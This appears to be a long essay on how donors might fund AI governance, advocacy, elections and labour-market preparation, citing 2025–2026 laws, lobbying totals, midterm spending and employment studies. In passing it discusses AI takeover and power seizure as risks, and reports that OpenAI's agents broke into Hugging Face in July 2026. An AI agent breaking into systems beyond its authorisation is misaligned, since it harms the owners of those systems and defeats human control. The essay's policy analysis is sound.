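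MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important decisions in such a period "grand challenges". A development qualifies if the way it is handled changes the expected value of the future by at least 0.1% of the difference in value between human extinction and an ideal civilisation. AI takeover is one, and they think it still gets too little attention. Others include new weapons, the treatment of digital minds, claims on resources in space and the concentration of power.

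Concentration of power is the clearest case of harm from AI that does what it's told. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who can desert or refuse to fire on a crowd. An army of drones that reliably obeyed one person would remove this check. Better alignment makes such an army more dependable, so alignment research doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arrive before an AI takeover, because AI systems could seize power more easily with the help of people who already have some than they could alone.

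The formula from the argument for alignment, (1 − p)V, can be extended to include the risk of dictatorship. Suppose that p, the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, is 5%, and that if no such catastrophe happens, there is a 10% chance of a permanent dictatorship that destroys 80% of V, the value of the future. The expected value is then 0.95 × 0.92V. Lowering p by one percentage point adds 0.0092V, and lowering the chance of dictatorship by one point adds 0.0076V, about 83% as much. On these invented numbers, which risk a donor should pay to reduce depends mainly on which is cheaper to reduce.

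### What can't wait for better AI

Supporters of alignment research can reply that aligned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would solve the other problems better than today's grantees can. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this in some cases. They see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology, or in paying people to search by hand for drugs that AI will soon find faster. But they think some work has to be done before superintelligence arrives.

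One reason to fund governance is that a problem may arrive before the AI that could solve it. Someone who uses a moderately capable system to seize a country will also control the more capable systems that follow. Another reason is that institutions are slow. Treaties take years to negotiate, and the politicians and chief executives in charge when superintelligence arrives may have taken their jobs years earlier.

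Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of them. They could agree now to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits, but once one country had won, it would have no reason to sign. Early rules may also last a long time. The Outer Space Treaty has hardly changed in nearly 60 years.

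Much of this argument depends on an intelligence explosion. If AI speeds up research only modestly, governments will have more time to learn from mistakes, and donors will have less reason to pay for preparation now. Some of the work that MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend also falls outside governance. For example, they want developers to decide in advance what an AI should do if a president's order might violate the constitution, which is partly a question about training. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025) also lists AI welfare, AI character and AI persuasion as neglected work.

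Governance can also create the dangers it is meant to prevent. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that surveillance could catch both terrorists and dissidents, and that a world government created to manage AI might be very hard to replace. A donor worried about concentrated power should be wary of proposals that give one agency or a few licensed companies control over the most capable systems, however much they would reduce accidents.

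### What donors contributed to two state laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers. State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to draft it and lobbying for it. The sponsors of SB 53 were Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, all advocacy nonprofits that depend on donors. The sponsors of SB 1047 included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had funded. Donated money paid for some of the work behind SB 53, but the law might have passed without it.

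Several other things helped SB 53 pass. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency and incident reporting, and Wiener amended the bill to follow it. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed. Wiener had also shown that he would introduce AI safety bills and keep trying after a defeat. The sponsors, the academics, Anthropic and Wiener could each claim credit for the law, and a donor who accepted every claim in full would count the same law four times.

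New York's RAISE Act is even harder to attribute. Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes wrote it, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53 and cut the largest fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. SB 53 probably made the New York law easier to sign, but it also gave opponents a weaker model to cite. SB 53's sponsors might deserve some credit for the signing and some blame for the weaker terms.

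The value of an advocacy grant is the increase in the chance of a law passing multiplied by the value of that law. If a $2 million campaign raises the chance from 50% to 55%, the donor pays $40 million per expected law. If a similar law would otherwise have passed two years later, that $40 million only brings the law forward by two years. Nobody can observe either probability. The campaigners know the most about what happened in private meetings, but they also want to impress their funders. A fair estimate would count the money spent on failed efforts such as SB 1047, which groups have little reason to advertise.

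It is also unclear how much the laws reduce risk. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The law requires disclosure and reporting rather than particular safeguards, so the breach shows how much it leaves to companies, but not that it failed. That month, Anthropic (2026) wrote that transparency alone was insufficient. It wants governments to be able to verify companies' safety claims and, eventually, to slow or block the release of very dangerous models.

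### Research or advocacy

Green-Lowe thinks donors who fund governance have mostly funded the wrong kind of work. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he estimates that the field had three researchers for every advocate, and calls this ratio backwards. He thinks the main problem is that AI developers have bad incentives, and that people already understand those incentives fairly well, so the remaining work is mostly political.

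Green-Lowe answers three reasons for waiting. Some people doubt that any policy is reliably good. He replies that making a chief executive get a second opinion before releasing a very expensive model is clearly better than not doing so. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote in 2021 that there was no consensus on what to do about AI, and by 2023 he tentatively favoured some policies. Green-Lowe thought that by 2025 it was too late to be tentative. Others say that advocates lack experience or that the movement has too few senior politicians. He thinks money and determination can fix both problems, but more academic research can't.

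This is a strong argument against having no rules, but a weaker one for any particular bill. An insurer, an auditor and a regulator would all give second opinions, but an auditor whom the company pays might approve almost everything. Advocates still need research to choose between these designs. In an exchange with critics, Green-Lowe accepted that the field should propose five to ten times as many ideas as it writes up as policies, but he objected to spending five to ten times as long on proposing ideas as on drafting policies.

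His complaint therefore supports funding the work of turning policy ideas into bills, which is a narrower change than moving money from all research to all advocacy. A donor could pay lawyers to draft a bill, estimate what it would cost and find the objections before an opponent does. This work is cheap compared with campaigning, and it is useful whichever party is in power. Another theoretical paper on liability probably adds less if nobody is available to draft the statute.

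Green-Lowe had an interest in the conclusion, since he ran an advocacy group and the first post in his series was partly a fundraiser for it. His ratio also compares numbers of people in 2025, before donors put tens of millions of dollars into advocacy in 2026. Most of that money went to elections, though, and a field with plenty of campaign advertising can still be short of people who know how to draft a law.

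### What American charities may spend on politics

American tax law treats research and advocacy differently. A charity under section 501(c)(3), whose donors can deduct their gifts, may not support or oppose any candidate for public office. It may do only a limited amount of lobbying.

Lobbying here means trying to influence specific legislation, either by approaching legislators or by urging the public to do so (grassroots lobbying). Many charities choose a fixed limit for it. Each year, they may spend on lobbying up to 20% of the first $500,000 of their mission spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, to a maximum of $1 million. No more than a quarter of the limit can go to grassroots lobbying. A charity that spends $5 million a year on its mission may therefore spend up to $400,000 on lobbying, including up to $100,000 on grassroots lobbying. One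 that spends $17 million reaches the $1 million maximum. Charities that don't choose the fixed limit must keep lobbying from becoming a "substantial part" of their work, which the law leaves vague.

Much governance work falls outside these limits. A charity can publish research that supports a bill if the research sets out the facts fully and fairly and doesn't urge readers to contact their legislators. It can also advise an agency on how to write a regulation, because the limits cover only legislation.

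Private foundations face tighter rules. Congress taxes their lobbying so heavily that in practice they don't lobby, and they can't earmark grants for it. But they can give general support to a public charity that does some lobbying.

A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit in pursuit of its purpose, and it can take part in elections if this isn't its main activity. Its donors get no charitable deduction. A super PAC, which exists to influence elections, can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. A wealthy person can therefore spend $100 million in ways that their foundation can't, and a donor who expects to want political influence later should consider this before putting the money into a charity.

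### What the industry spends on lobbying

Lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in Washington in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. In the first quarter of 2026, Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for six technology companies, more than one for every two members of Congress. Many of them also work on other subjects.

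The AI developers spend less on lobbying than the big technology companies, but their totals are rising quickly. Anthropic reported $1.6 million for the first quarter and OpenAI $1 million (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). They spent $1.97 million and $1.2 million in the second quarter (The Next Web, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*), and $2.11 million and $1.53 million in the third (Infobae). Over the nine months, Anthropic spent about $5.7 million and OpenAI $3.7 million. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

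The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the combined third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, but the companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods. The methods do differ, so the filings aren't strictly comparable, but this doesn't obviously explain an extra $1.7 million, and the filings are the safer figures.

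This money isn't all on one side. Anthropic has publicly supported state transparency laws and tighter controls on chip exports, although Infobae quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action as saying that all the money favours no regulation. Safety nonprofits spend far less on lobbying than either developer. By one count, the Center for AI Safety's political arm spent $310,000 in all of 2025, less than Anthropic now spends in two weeks.

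### The 2026 midterms

Two networks of political committees fought over AI in the November 2026 elections. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with money from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It wants federal rules to replace state ones (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First to support candidates who want stricter rules. The main figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

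| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54M | More than $63M, by its own count |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8M against him | $15M for him |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

These figures are inexact. Leading the Future had announced $140 million in commitments, more than twice what it is known to have spent. Public First's total is hard to confirm from election filings. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) uses federal records to put the two networks' combined spending on primaries at $50.7 million. Leading the Future's share was $27.4 million, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which leaves about $23 million for Public First. The other $40 million or so of Public First's total could include later spending, state races, transfers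 to other committees and running costs.

The networks' win records don't measure their influence. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. The Manhattan congressional race of Bores, who had written New York's AI law, is more informative because both sides spent heavily on it. Public First supported Bores and outspent its rival almost two to one. He still lost, though he might have lost by more without its help.

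Candidates who win don't always support the policies their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertising for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Its largest general election effort was for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, despite $4.8 million from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a closely linked committee. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost.

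The attack on Bores also helped the other side raise money. On 30 June, days after his primary, Public First Action, the nonprofit in Public First's network, reported raising more than $80 million in total, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Its organisers credited a backlash against the industry's spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future. Safety donors could provoke their opponents in the same way. If each dollar they spend leads the industry to spend another 50 cents equally effectively, half the benefit of their spending is cancelled.

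### Anthropic's $40 million

In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) organisation, and attached conditions to the gift, although Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented it as money for candidates. When the company gave another $20 million in July, it explained that both gifts were for public education and policy work and that Public First Action could not use either to influence an election.

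Such a condition limits the use of Anthropic's money more than it limits the organisation, because Public First Action can pay its policy staff with that money and spend other donors' money on elections. How much this frees for elections depends on how much it would have spent on policy anyway. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, separately gave $1 million of his own money to Public First's super PACs, according to Sledge.

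Anthropic's share of the total is also uncertain. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* says that half of Public First Action's $80 million came from Anthropic. But the group announced the $80 million three weeks before the second gift. Unless that figure already included the gift, the total should have risen to at least $100 million, making Anthropic's share 40% or less. Either way, one AI company supplies a large part of the money for the main group campaigning for AI regulation.

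### A plan to spend billions

A 2026 proposal for the OpenAI Foundation's money would go much further, putting billions of dollars into films, advertising, lobbying and elections. Its author argues that a field of a few thousand people can't use that much money for research, while the media and campaign industries can start spending it at once. Barack Obama's 2012 presidential campaign alone cost $1.1 billion.

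The proposal rests partly on evidence that voters support AI regulation but care more about other issues. In September 2025, Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. But in the Yale Youth Poll of spring 2026, AI ranked near the bottom of 30 issues, scoring 24% compared with 84% for the cost of living and 75% for healthcare. Legislators have little to fear from voters who support a policy but don't think about it, so the plan would spend money on drawing voters' attention to AI policy.

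Spending money on media effectively is hard. The proposal mentions a documentary about AI that got good reviews but earned only $713,480 in American cinemas, or roughly 64,000 tickets. It blames poor distribution and points to *The Social Dilemma*, which Netflix promoted to subscribers and which reached 100 million households. That could be right, but nobody knows beforehand which film will reach that many people. Election spending can also fail. In the midterms, Elon Musk spent about $224 million to help Republicans in Texas, and they lost nearly every statewide race, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

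Voters also seem to have become more worried without billions from philanthropists. By election day, two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to the NBC exit poll, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. The questions differ, so this doesn't prove that AI now ranks higher among voters' priorities. Someone who votes against a data centre because of electricity prices may also have no opinion on safety tests. A media campaign would have to turn general dislike of AI into support for particular laws, but that is a smaller job than creating concern from nothing and might need much less money.

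The plan also has a legal problem because the OpenAI Foundation, as a charity, could not pay for the election campaigns and could pay for only limited lobbying. It could fund a documentary or neutral public education, but following the law would remove much of the political spending the plan relies on.

### Backlash and partisanship

A failed research project usually wastes only its budget, but failed advocacy can make later laws harder to pass. Commenters on Green-Lowe's post gave President Biden's executive order on AI as an example. Safety advocates had worked with his administration, and one commenter thought the mere association with Biden had turned Republicans against policies they had previously considered neutral. Another doubted that the opposition would last.

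Green-Lowe's remedy is to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. He thinks bipartisan advocacy is harmless and that fear of a backlash can't justify having no advocates. This advice is sensible but may be getting harder to follow. Many Democrats campaigned against technology companies in 2026 and won, and the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus called protecting people from "AI billionaires" a top priority for the new House majority.

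Democrats can't pass a federal law by themselves. AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out in a statement quoted by NDTV Profit, and the president can veto it. Donors who want federal rules therefore need Republican allies, but most of the Republicans backed by the AI committees lost. One remaining ally is Celeste Maloy of Utah, whom Public First supported. She has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. A modest grant to a conservative group that takes AI risk seriously might do more for federal legislation than another $5 million for Democrats in competitive seats.

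The obstacles to passing a federal law also protect existing state laws. Leading the Future wants Congress to override those laws, while Anthropic (2026) made its February donation partly to oppose overriding them unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Forty-one senators can usually block such a bill. Money spent defending state laws may therefore be more likely to succeed than money spent seeking a new federal law, although success would only preserve what the states already have.

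### Premature rules

Legislators can write rules before anyone knows what to require. A law that named particular tests in 2023 would not have covered much of what agents did in 2026, and companies might have treated passing those tests as proof of safety. Rules also give some groups a reason to resist changes, and an auditing firm that makes its money from an outdated test will lobby to keep it.

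Green-Lowe answers that nobody needs to know whether superintelligence will arrive in 2027 or 2047 to see that the right amount of regulation is not zero. He is probably right about incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which cost little and would be useful under almost any theory of how AI goes wrong. His argument is weaker for licensing or technical standards, which could exclude careful small developers or give officials false confidence if poorly designed. A donor can allow for this by favouring bills that expire unless legislators renew them, or that let an agency update the tests.

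### Whether the chance is open now

Political interest in AI safety rises and falls. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* compares the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023 with its successor in Paris in early 2025, where Vice President JD Vance said he was not there to talk about AI safety. A claim in 2023 that governments had to act then or never would have looked wrong two years later, when New York and California passed AI safety laws.

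The break-in at Hugging Face and the other incidents of 2026 have revived that interest. The Federal Trade Commission has demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Wiener will enter Congress in January along with Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's AI law. Nobody knows how long the interest will last. A recession or a war could draw attention away from AI, while another serious incident could make much stronger laws possible.

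Donors can prepare for both a crisis and a quiet year. Green-Lowe said his group's main strategy was to get legislation ready, discuss it with policymakers and be prepared for a crisis. He urged Congress to act immediately but was not especially optimistic that it would. A drafted bill with sponsors from both parties keeps some of its value through a quiet year if someone updates it, while campaign advertising loses most of its value the day after the vote. Unless a particular bill is close to passing, the uncertainty about timing is a reason to fund drafting and long-term relationships before advertisements.

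## The argument for funding labour-market preparation

Laws on incident reporting don't help a graduate who can't find a first job now that employers give that work to AI. Donors who would put labour-market preparation first expect AI to displace many workers or cut labour's share of income. They also believe that existing institutions will respond too slowly, that affordable measures would help, and that philanthropy can add something governments don't.

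So far the harm seems to fall mainly on young people starting their careers, and economists disagree about how much of it AI has caused. Some measures are supported by good evidence, but researchers mostly tested them on problems unlike the one AI may be creating. Donors therefore have a stronger case for funding measurement and trials than for funding the retraining of large numbers of workers.

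### Jobs overall

American unemployment was 4% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, according to the L.A. Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, though economists had expected them to add 90,000, and 178,000 people left the workforce. But monthly payroll figures are volatile, and the economy had added an average of 70,000 jobs a month in 2026, up from 9,700 in 2025.

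Layoffs are also rare. Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026) reports that weekly new claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000, the lowest since 1969, though the Thanksgiving holiday reduced the number a little. It also reports that Procter & Gamble and Allstate at least hinted that AI was behind large job cuts, which is a warning sign because earlier companies blaming AI had mostly been in technology. But companies can use AI as an excuse for cuts they wanted anyway, as Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI, has argued.

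### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most prominent evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how far a language model could take over their tasks.

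Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

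This gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people, rather than dismissing more. The declines are concentrated in occupations where, according to Anthropic's usage data, people use Claude to automate tasks, and don't appear where people mainly use it to assist their work. This pattern is the best evidence that AI is partly responsible, because interest rates and remote work wouldn't obviously produce it.

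Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured AI's effect. In their summary of the results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they warn that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys and that some of the differences began before generative AI spread. Young workers' employment fell 18 percentage points further in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees halves this to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work cuts it to 8, with a 95% confidence interval from a 19-point fall to a 3-point rise.

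This could mean that something other than AI hurt jobs that employ many graduates, or that the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. The data can't yet separate these explanations.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates in the US government's monthly household survey. It compared June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers for 22- to 25-year-olds who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. It also compared these graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

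Both studies can be right. A graduate who hoped to become an analyst but works in a café is missing from an exposed occupation without being unemployed. A household survey contains relatively few recent graduates, so it can miss a moderate effect. Fairlie and Wu's result is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment, but weaker evidence about whether graduates are getting the careers they trained for.

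*Class of 2026* (2026), from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, finds that unemployment rose over three years for young workers both with and without degrees. It concludes that AI is probably not driving the rise, since workers without degrees are much less likely to hold jobs exposed to AI.

### The dispute over remote work

Remote work might explain much of the decline in junior hiring, because managers find it harder to supervise and teach beginners from a distance. The jobs people can do from home are also often the ones AI can help with. The correlation between occupations' rankings on these two measures is 0.77.

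In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) tried to separate the effects of AI and remote work on junior hiring, using 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When each is modelled separately, a large increase in exposure (two standard deviations) to either AI or remote work predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When the same model includes both, the remote-work effect remains, but the AI effect shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

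Emanuel (2026), in the New York Fed post *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, reaches a similar conclusion from unemployment data. In what it calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation, the post estimates that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates between 2017–19 and 2022–24. The timing also supports this explanation, since the relative fall in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before anyone could use ChatGPT (Forked Lightning, *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*).

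When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the explanation with Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, their 18-point gap fell only to 15 points. Their data run into 2026 and show the gap widening long after offices first closed. The studies measure different outcomes, so neither is conclusive, but remote work explains the start of the decline better than its continuation. Forked Lightning suggests that remote work prepared the way for AI by breaking junior jobs into routine tasks that a machine could read.

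Lambert and Schindler think better management could solve the problems that remote work creates for beginners, whereas a decline caused mainly by AI would need more dramatic remedies. A donor who paid for those remedies now might be addressing the wrong cause.

NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms by Ramp and Revelio Labs. At the firms investing most in AI, entry-level employment grew by 12% in the two years after adoption. This doesn't settle how AI affects entry-level jobs overall, because growing firms may be more likely to buy AI, and the jobs they add could be offset by losses at rivals that shrink as a result.

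### Results outside the United States

French and German data show a pattern much like the American one. In France, permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds have fallen by 28.3% since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to *L'IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes* (Bertheau, 2026). *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that departures have also fallen, and that total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI heavily and other firms.

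Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that Germany's ifo Institute found a 14% fall in full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Over the same period, total employment grew by 1.8% in the most exposed occupations and fell by 6.4% in the least exposed. The ifo Institute warns that longer education and a shrinking young population could explain part of the result.

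Evidence from Canada and the EU, however, suggests that AI is not driving the decline in youth hiring. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that the hiring rate for Canadians aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could replace workers. Eurofound, an EU agency, studied all 27 member states and sorted occupations by how much workers actually use AI. According to Infobae, it found that hiring in the occupations that use AI most slowed after 2022 by similar proportions for young and older workers.

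Canadian and European firms can buy the same AI systems as American ones, so any general effect of AI on young workers should eventually appear there too. For now, donors should not assume that the American gap will spread everywhere.

### The forecast

AI's effects on jobs could be large in five years even if they are weak today. The economists NPR interviewed disagree about how much AI has already affected jobs, but all of them expect a major shift in employment. The estimate that AI could eliminate as many as 25 million American jobs describes what companies might do with systems they have barely begun to use.

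Earlier forecasts are a reason for caution. Anthropic notes that a prominent study identified about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, but a decade later most of those jobs had healthy employment growth. Even an accurate list of the tasks AI can do wouldn't show how many people employers will need. If cheaper software leads customers to order much more of it, a company may keep all its programmers.

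The forecast about labour's share of income follows a long decline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) puts the share at its lowest since records began in 1947. It had stayed between about 62% and 65% until the turn of the century, according to the L.A. Times' *Why are workers feeling so stressed?* (2026), and was 55.3% in early 2025.

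About seven points of the nine-point fall from 62% therefore came before the second quarter of 2025. AI may have contributed to the latest 2.5 points, but nobody has shown how much. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) cites economist Gregory Daco's view that recent productivity gains predate AI. Pay can also rise while workers' share falls if the economy grows fast enough, so a falling share doesn't by itself show that workers are getting poorer.

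### Whether institutions will respond too slowly

Governments can move quickly when many people lose their jobs at once. In March 2020, within weeks of the first pandemic closures, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, and the United States spent more than $500 billion on them that year. Governments were much slower to help American towns that lost factories to Chinese competition in the 2000s, when the damage was concentrated in particular places and spread over years.

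The recent slowdown in junior hiring resembles the second case. Someone who never gets a first job doesn't appear in the count of people claiming benefits, and few American graduates have earned enough to qualify for them. A rule that automatically expanded help when claims rose would not have expanded it in November 2026, because claims were the lowest since 1969.

Delay could also hurt the people affected. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) found that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession initially earned about 9% less than those who graduated in better times, and took about ten years to catch up. If AI caused a similar problem, waiting five years for conclusive evidence would leave several graduating classes without timely help.

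The premise is therefore plausible if hiring declines slowly, but less plausible if there is a sudden wave of layoffs. A donor who expects sudden layoffs can do the most good by helping governments design benefits in advance, since legislators will probably fund them once voters are losing their jobs.

### What trials of training and job-search help found

Retraining has a poor reputation, but its results vary widely around the average. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018) combined 857 estimates from 207 studies of programmes for unemployed people. Training raised the chance of having a job by about 2 percentage points in the first year after the programme, and by nearly 7 points after that. Job-search help raised it by only 1 or 2 points, but is usually much cheaper. Many of the studies compared participants with similar non-participants instead of assigning people to programmes at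 random.

A large American trial was less encouraging about general training. Fortson and colleagues (2017), in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, randomly assigned about 35,000 people to three levels of help under the main federal training law of the time. One group could get only basic services such as job listings, a second could also get individual help from staff, and a third could get both of these and money for training. Staff help raised earnings over 30 months by an estimated 7–20%, but access to training money produced no further gain. However, many people who were refused the money trained anyway, and those who trained lost time they could have spent earning.

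Sector-specific programmes have done better. Staff choose an industry where employers are hiring, screen applicants, teach the skills those employers want and help trainees find jobs. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth, Hendra and Schaberg, 2022) reviewed randomised trials and found earnings gains of 12–34% after training. The gains came largely from moving people into better-paid occupations, not simply from getting more people into work.

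Job-search meetings can be useful even when they are cheap. Michaelides, Poe-Yamagata and colleagues (2012) evaluated a Nevada programme that combined such a meeting with a check on whether people still qualified for benefits. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) studied Americans who had lost jobs to foreign trade. If their new job paid less than $50,000 a year, the insurance paid half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Only workers aged 50 or over could get it, so the study compared people just above and below that age.

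| Measure | Main result | Approximate cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada's job-search meetings | About three fewer weeks on benefits | $200 |
| WorkAdvance, sector-specific training | Earnings about 14% higher in the second year | $5,200–6,700 |
| Year Up, training and internships for young adults | Earnings roughly $7,000–8,000 a year higher | $28,000, more than half paid by employers |
| American wage insurance | Roughly $18,000 more in earnings over four years | Up to $10,000 in benefits |

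Some of these measures can pay for themselves. In Nevada, the meetings reduced benefit payments by several times what they cost. Hyman and colleagues estimate that wage insurance in the United States also covered its cost, because people returned to work sooner, paid taxes and drew fewer benefits. An earlier Canadian trial offered displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings if they quickly took a lower-paid full-time job, but it found at most a small effect. The American result is therefore a good reason to run another trial, but not enough to forecast the effect of wage insurance with confidence.

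### How well those measures fit AI

Wage insurance can't help someone who has never had a job, and the American version excluded anyone under 50. If AI continues to harm workers mainly by reducing entry-level jobs, a donor should test measures for new entrants, such as apprenticeships, subsidies for first-time hires and programmes like Year Up. Better mentoring for remote beginners might also be worthwhile, and would help even if remote work turned out to be the main cause of the shortage of entry-level jobs.

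Sector-specific training can also go out of date. Some of the best results came from preparing people for jobs in computer support and office work, and the ifo Institute now names computer support and administrative work as areas where automation deserves particular attention. A programme that worked in 2015 might now train people for an occupation that stops hiring before they finish. Its method of choosing a growing sector with employers' help is still useful, but trainers would have to repeat that choice often.

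Programmes can also help participants at other people's expense. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, studied job-search help for educated young people in France. They randomly varied the share of jobseekers who got help in each area, so they could also measure the effect on those who got none. Participants were more likely to find stable jobs, but the gains faded and came partly at the expense of jobseekers who got no help. This displacement was worse where jobs were scarce. Most evaluations only compare participants with non-participants, so they can count a job as a gain even when a non-participant would otherwise have got it.

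Many of the measures would lose much of their value if AI could do most work cheaply. Training moves people from occupations with too few openings into occupations with more, but it can't create demand for human labour across the economy. Siddarth and Zaremba sensibly want to judge programmes by whether they lead to better work and more stability, but a pilot that passes this test in 2027 could still fail if AI later took over most work, as its funder fears.

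### What philanthropy can add

Philanthropy is too small to replace lost income. Labour's share of output in the American nonfarm business sector has fallen by 2.5 points since early 2025. The sector produces roughly three-quarters of GDP, so that fall represents more than $500 billion a year. Americans gave about $590 billion to charity for all purposes in 2024. Even training is expensive at scale. At $6,000 a person, RAISE US's $500 million would train about 83,000 people.

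Supporters can reply that donors should pay to find out which programmes work and let governments fund the programmes themselves. A trial that gave wage insurance to 1,000 people would cost at most $10 million in benefits under the American rules. If the results led a state to adopt a good design or avoid a bad one, the donor could affect far more money than the trial cost.

Measurement has a similar advantage, since $50 million a year from donors would equal about 7% of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual budget of roughly $700 million. That would be enough to pay for larger surveys or links between payroll and education records. Public statistics also lack much of the data needed to explain the present decline, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues had to get payroll data from ADP and data on how people use AI from Anthropic. A public institution with regular access to such data could check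 results that now depend on companies' cooperation.

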